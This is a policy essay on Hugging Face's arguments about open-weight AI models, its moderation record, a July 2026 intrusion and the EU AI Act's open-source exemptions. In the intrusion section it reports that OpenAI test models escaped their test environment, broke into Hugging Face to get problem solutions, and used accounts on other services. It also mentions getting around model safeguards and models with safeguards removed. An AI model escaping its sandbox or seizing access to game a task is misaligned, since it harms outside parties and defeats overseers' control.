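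Hugging Face answered each point. On withdrawal, it pointed out that a company may be reluctant to switch off a closed model that its paying customers depend on. A well-run platform, by contrast, can attach warnings, steer users to safer models, restrict access or remove a model, "drastically reducing availability". It conceded that these measures do not work for files shared through systems like BitTorrent.

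Hugging Face argued in its comment that refusals added at the end of training are fragile in closed models too, and that developers should build safety in earlier. The developers of StarCoder 2, an open model for writing code, removed known malware from its training data so that it would be harder to fine-tune for misuse. This is a better defence than a refusal because the user has nothing to strip out. But it works best when the dangerous material is separate from the useful material. A model that is very good at finding and fixing software flaws has learned most of what it needs to exploit them.

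### What the government did

The NTIA received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. Developers could meanwhile go on publishing weights.

This was close to what Hugging Face wanted, and the agency used the same basic idea of marginal risk. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models and from smaller models and other technology, and if a future release would add to what earlier open models had made possible.

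Under the last requirement, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any one step looking significant. The NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

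In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Developers of open models had objected that they could not shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Hugging Face contributed to joint comments on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hugging Face made the same objection to the federal threshold.

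President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting duty and the order's support for the NTIA's monitoring plan. Some monitoring continued at NIST, which Hugging Face had wanted in charge of standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests leading models, including Chinese ones.

### Open models in 2026

Hugging Face's 2024 comment described models much weaker than the ones people can download today. The company noted that realistic AI output often cost more than human work, and that hostile states would probably rather build their own systems. The NTIA thought no model, open or closed, helped more with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did.

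In July 2026, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June (CAISI, 2026). It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It matched OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2 in general ability and Anthropic's four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of American models did. It resisted jailbreaking better than other open Chinese models, but CAISI noted that people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

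Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models on their own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). By August Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system. The company presented this as helping defenders. That same week, the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

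Hugging Face's test still works here, but the result is less reassuring. Models like GLM-5.2 lower the cost of an attack, and very few criminals could train anything comparable. Whether open weights are then riskier than an API depends on how well closed providers can spot and block attackers. Hugging Face would soon gather some evidence on that itself.

### The moderation record

Hugging Face's main answer to the problem that released weights can't be recalled was platform governance, so its own record as a platform matters a good deal. In its comment, the company gave the example of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan and put on the Hub in 2022. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads. The company was willing to judge a model by its purpose,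 but this model was notorious and had drawn many complaints, and it is harder to deal with thousands of obscure ones.

Hugging Face also told the NTIA that it required documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. The requirement is sensible for popular general models, whose faults spread to many products, but it doesn't address a model built to imitate one particular woman, which can seriously harm her after a single download.

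The company wrote that it had acted against models trained to reproduce people's voices or likenesses without consent. Journalists have found this enforcement patchy. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* described how the company treated imitations of two presidents differently. In July 2025 the outlet's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models of real people to the Hub after Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned them under pressure from payment processors.

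Hugging Face removed some of the models journalists reported to it but left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When Transformer checked again for *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, most of the users it had identified still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their material was gone.

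*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, and the overwhelming majority were on Civitai, not Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traced a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos to a few models, whose variants people mostly got from a few sites. This supports Hugging Face's view that platforms can make a difference. If most users get their tools from a few sites, removing the tools there will deter many of them. This concentration also makes a platform's failures more harmful.

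The most damaging evidence concerns Spaces, the part of the Hub where people run AI tools in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European watchdog AI Forensics, describes image-editing Spaces that the group set up to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% involved a minor. The researchers also reviewed almost 500 existing Spaces. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded, according to the letter from Senator Maggie Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee published.

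A Space runs online, so Hugging Face can switch it off at any time, just as OpenAI can close an account. The difficulty of recalling weights is therefore no defence here. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. A week after its report, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces that can make such images. It does not filter every request, but it would help moderators find the Spaces they need to check. France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

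Models with their safeguards removed present a similar difficulty. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. Hugging Face took down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. Some of these models have legitimate uses, including in security research, which a blanket ban would also block. But moderating mostly in response to press reports falls well short of the governance the company described to the NTIA.

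### The July 2026 intrusion

In February 2026, Hugging Face filed comments with the US government on the security of AI agents, five months before such agents broke into its systems.

On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous system had entered part of its infrastructure. Over a weekend, the system had carried out many thousands of actions and reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police. It did not yet know whose system it was.

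OpenAI (2026) gave the answer five days later. It had been testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype, on a set of hacking problems. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters it applies to customers. The models broke out of the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the problems, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI later shut the prototype down and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

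The attack came from inside a closed laboratory and used neither published weights nor a public API. Hugging Face's 2024 test did not cover this source of danger. Keeping weights private does not protect the public if the developer's own tests are insecure. But OpenAI could turn the prototype off because its weights had stayed private.

After the attack, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial American models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the data and stolen credentials in-house, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Delangue told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", and that open source was the fastest way to give defenders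 the abilities attackers already have (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

The episode is good evidence that open weights can help a defender in an emergency, and they offer confidentiality that is hard to match with a hosted service. By Hugging Face's own account, a separate AI-assisted system raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, then helped reconstruct what had happened. GLM-5.2 did not repel the attack, although headlines such as TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* credited it with containing the intruder. Many victims would not have the hardware and skilled staff that let Hugging Face run a very large model at short notice.

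No one compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model set up for security work. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders easier access to its models. Such programmes could solve much of the problem for companies that join before an attack, though those companies would still need the provider's approval.

The blocked requests are also relevant to Hugging Face's own test. Commercial safeguards that recognise attack material well enough to stop an investigator can presumably stop some attackers too, which is one of the conditions under which open weights are riskier than an API. This is not decisive, because skilled attackers may get round the safeguards. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got round the safeguards on one of them.

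David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded from the episode that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini). Hugging Face had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's position is easier to defend, because an investigator's need for a capable model can justify special access for investigators without justifying it for everyone.

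The intrusion also revived the debate in Washington over restricting open-weight models. A ban on American releases would not have kept GLM-5.2 from attackers, because a company in Beijing published it. If American firms had been banned from using Chinese models, Hugging Face's investigators could not have used them, but criminals still could have.

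## Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in fields like hiring and policing. Because a law was clearly coming in Brussels, Hugging Face argued there over which duties open developers should carry, whereas in Washington it argued over whether the government should restrict open models at all.

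### Volunteers under a law for products

The Commission's first draft regulated AI systems and had no separate rules for the models inside them, so a model in a public repository generally fell outside the draft until someone built it into a covered system. The EU's two legislative bodies then extended the law to general models. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to apply many of the high-risk duties to "general purpose AI systems", open source or not. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which the Stanford researchers used for their compliance scores, included separate duties for "foundation models".

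Parliament's draft exempted open-source components unless they were supplied commercially, but one sentence appeared to withhold this exemption from foundation models. If so, a volunteer group that trained a language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub warned that the law might regulate "upstream open source projects as if they are commercial products".

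In July 2023 Hugging Face published a joint response with five other organisations: Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences; EleutherAI; GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code; LAION, a non-profit that compiles training data; and Open Future, a European think tank. Their position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, picked out four of Parliament's duties as impractical for volunteers:

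- running a quality management system, which needs a definite product and staff who know the law;
- involving independent experts, if this meant paying outside auditors;
- measuring energy use, which only the owner of the computers can do accurately;
- keeping documentation for ten years, when many projects have no legal entity to keep it.

EleutherAI had itself worked for nearly three years as an informal group of volunteers. It also wrote that its cloud providers considered some of the energy information proprietary.

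The quality system requirement was one of the more serious obstacles for a group that publishes research, because such a group has no finished product to build the system around and can't afford staff to run it. Keeping a document for ten years is easy on a platform like the Hub, but somebody still has to be legally responsible for it.

### What the coalition asked for

Only two of the coalition's five requests were for exemptions. It wanted the law to say clearly that developing open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories does not count as putting a product on the market. It argued that open-source development depends on letting others study and change the work, and that the company that later builds a component into a product should make sure the product complies. Hugging Face and GitHub had a direct interest because they run such repositories. They also had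 a precedent in the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which spared open-source software platforms from having to filter uploads.

The coalition also wanted the research exemption to cover limited tests in real-world conditions, which Parliament had excluded to avoid creating a loophole. Researchers often put an experimental model online as a demo so that people without technical skills can look for its faults. These demos are useful, but Parliament's caution looks wiser after what AI Forensics found in Spaces, since anyone could claim the exemption for an undressing tool by calling it a demo.

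The coalition asked for proportionate duties on foundation models. Every such model on the market would need a risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and meaningful transparency. Heavier duties, such as quality management, would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass some threshold. The coalition argued that Parliament's rules assumed one organisation controlled all of a model's development. Few open projects work that way, so the rules would have left the field to the largest companies. The coalition proposed that the AI Office, a planned EU regulator, choose the threshold. It did not specify computing power as the measure, which Hugging Face opposed in its comment to the NTIA.

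The coalition also supported the AI Office, because regulating a fast-changing technology takes expertise and advice from open developers. Finally, it asked for a definition of "AI component", since it was unclear exactly what Parliament's exemption covered. The missing definition also affected the coalition's own plan, and the paper doesn't resolve the problem. If a model is a component, a developer who only uploads it to the Hub has put nothing on the market and might not owe even the basic duties.

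### What the law adopted

The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Parts of the Act match the coalition's requests, but Parliament had written much of the open-source text before the coalition published its paper, so the match is not evidence of influence.

Article 2(12), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or have disclosure duties under Article 50, as chatbots do. The exemption is narrow because the Act places nearly all its duties on these excepted systems.

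Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter more to model developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including the training process and test results;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' requests to keep their work out of training data;
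- publish a summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, but Article 54 waives this duty for open models that meet the same conditions.

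Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. According to a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, this is because open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. This addresses a weakness in Delangue's testimony, where he treated openness as the remedy for secret use of copyrighted works.

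The Act waives technical documentation for most open foundation models, which is more lenient than the coalition's own proposal to keep it as a basic duty for every foundation model on the market.

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, explain who qualifies. Recital 102 allows licences to require credit to the original provider and distribution on the same or comparable terms. Recital 103 withholds the exemptions from components that a provider sells or otherwise monetises, for example through paid support or by using personal data for most purposes. It makes an exception for deals between very small companies, and publishing in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation.

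The coalition had also asked that publishing in a repository not count as putting something on the market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that making a model available for download does count. Anyone who develops a general-purpose model and publishes it on the Hub under their own name is therefore its provider. Hugging Face doesn't become the provider merely by hosting it.

The other requests had mixed results. The Act does not define "AI component", though Recital 103 includes software, data and models in the term. The Act provides for an AI Office within the Commission. It does not require developers of open tools and components, other than general-purpose models, to help the companies that use them, and Recital 89 encourages these developers to write model cards. But Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from the research exemption.

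None of the exemptions for general-purpose models applies to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that figure, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows, and it can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers must test models with systemic risk, including by deliberately attacking them, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

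### Three models and their duties

Developers can estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, developers count only those.

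- OLMo 2 32B, from the American non-profit Ai2: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24.
- Qwen2.5-72B, the Alibaba model whose chat version Chaumond announced as HuggingChat's default: 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10^24.
- Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

All three exceed 10^23 operations, the point above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose.

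| Model | Licence | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Standard open-source licence (Apache 2.0) | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Firms with more than 100 million monthly users need Alibaba's permission for commercial use | The same, plus both kinds of documentation and an EU representative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Firms with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission | All of the above, plus notification and the systemic-risk duties |

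Alibaba loses the exemption because of one clause that affects very few companies, and could regain it by choosing a standard open-source licence. Meta could not, because models above the threshold don't qualify under any licence. Qwen2.5-72B was not far below the threshold, and would have crossed it if Alibaba had trained it on a little over 23 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion.

The estimates leave out later fine-tuning, which also counts towards the total. All three models reached the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. By then Meta could reasonably argue that a model from 2024 no longer matches the most advanced ones.

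### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and providers can follow to show that they comply. Hugging Face answered a consultation in September 2024 and commented on all three drafts of the Code. It sent general comments on the first draft in November and a separate response in December on the draft's treatment of systemic risks, then commented on the second draft in January 2025 and the third in March. In May it responded to a consultation on the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models. Hugging Face's public list of these filings does not include meetings with officials or spending on lobbying, which organisations declare in the EU's Transparency Register.

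The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its transparency chapter does not apply to open models that qualify for the exemption, and its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them. Ending the requirement at publication is sensible because anyone can then download the weights, but it means the chapter relies heavily on the tests a developer runs before release.

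The Commission published its guidelines eight days later. They set out the conditions for the open-source exemption more fully than the earlier working paper did, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses.

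Two other points suit Hugging Face. Developers may use reasonable safety measures such as verifying users, as LexBlog notes, so they can gate access to a model without necessarily losing the exemption. The guidelines also interpret monetisation quite generously. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a developer loses the exemption by selling the model under a second licence or requiring users' data for access. Developers may sell optional services alongside a free model if people can use the model fully without them. Many companies that publish on the Hub make money this way, and a strict reading of Recital 103, which mentions paid support and services on a software platform, could have excluded them.

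The Commission also decided that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they need to document only their own changes. This exempts almost everyone who adapts models on the Hub from a provider's obligations.

These results fit Hugging Face's interests, but the Commission also consulted model providers, civil society, academics and national governments, and its FAQ does not credit any company with a change. Hugging Face has since published a guide on its blog, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), to help developers work out which duties apply to them.

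### The law in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, bans more practices and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission's updated text of Article 53 shows no amendments, so the open-source exemption remains in place. The new bans also cover open-source systems, because Article 2(12) doesn't exempt them from the prohibitions in Article 5.

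The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then and now expects providers to have their documents ready.

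### Open-washing and gaps in oversight

The exemptions were controversial from the start. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) describes a dispute between people who feared the law would stifle innovation and people who worried about the security risks of unrestricted release. Other critics objected that companies would label restricted models "open" to escape regulation, a practice known as open-washing.

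Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, made this case in 2024. They compared more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and the makers often withheld information about training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against judging whether a model is open by a single feature, such as its licence.

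The 2025 guidelines answer part of this criticism well. A model doesn't qualify as open source if its licence restricts commercial use, whatever the company calls it, and this rules out both Llama and Qwen2.5-72B. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also don't require developers to release their training data or code. The Act's definition of open source is therefore weaker than the Open Source Initiative's, and a large company that publishes little except weights can get the same exemptions as a group of volunteers. inno3's *Open Source and AI* likewise finds a "narrow interpretation" of open source in the Act.

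Defenders can answer that the training summary still applies and that regulators can ask any provider for information, but this helps regulators more than customers. A European start-up that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model has to meet the high-risk duties itself, but the model's developer owes it no documentation. The start-up can test the weights, but the coalition itself pointed out in its paper that much of what shapes a system's behaviour, such as its training data, is not apparent from the finished system. The channel that the European Commission announced in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is also of little use to the start-up, because it handles breaches of the Act, and a developer exempt from providing documentation breaks no rule by withholding it.

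The systemic-risk threshold can also miss capable open models. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests in January 2025, was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, which is a reasonable safeguard if it does so before release.

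Modified models are harder to regulate. Removing the safeguards from Qwen2.5-72B takes far less than a third of its original training computation, so the person who does it doesn't become a provider. The same is probably true of most "uncensored" models on the Hub. The Commission set the threshold high to avoid burdening thousands of developers who make harmless changes, which is a fair reason. But the high threshold leaves the Hub's own moderators as the main check on these models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models place no duty on a site that only hosts them, and the EU regulates how such sites handle illegal content under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.
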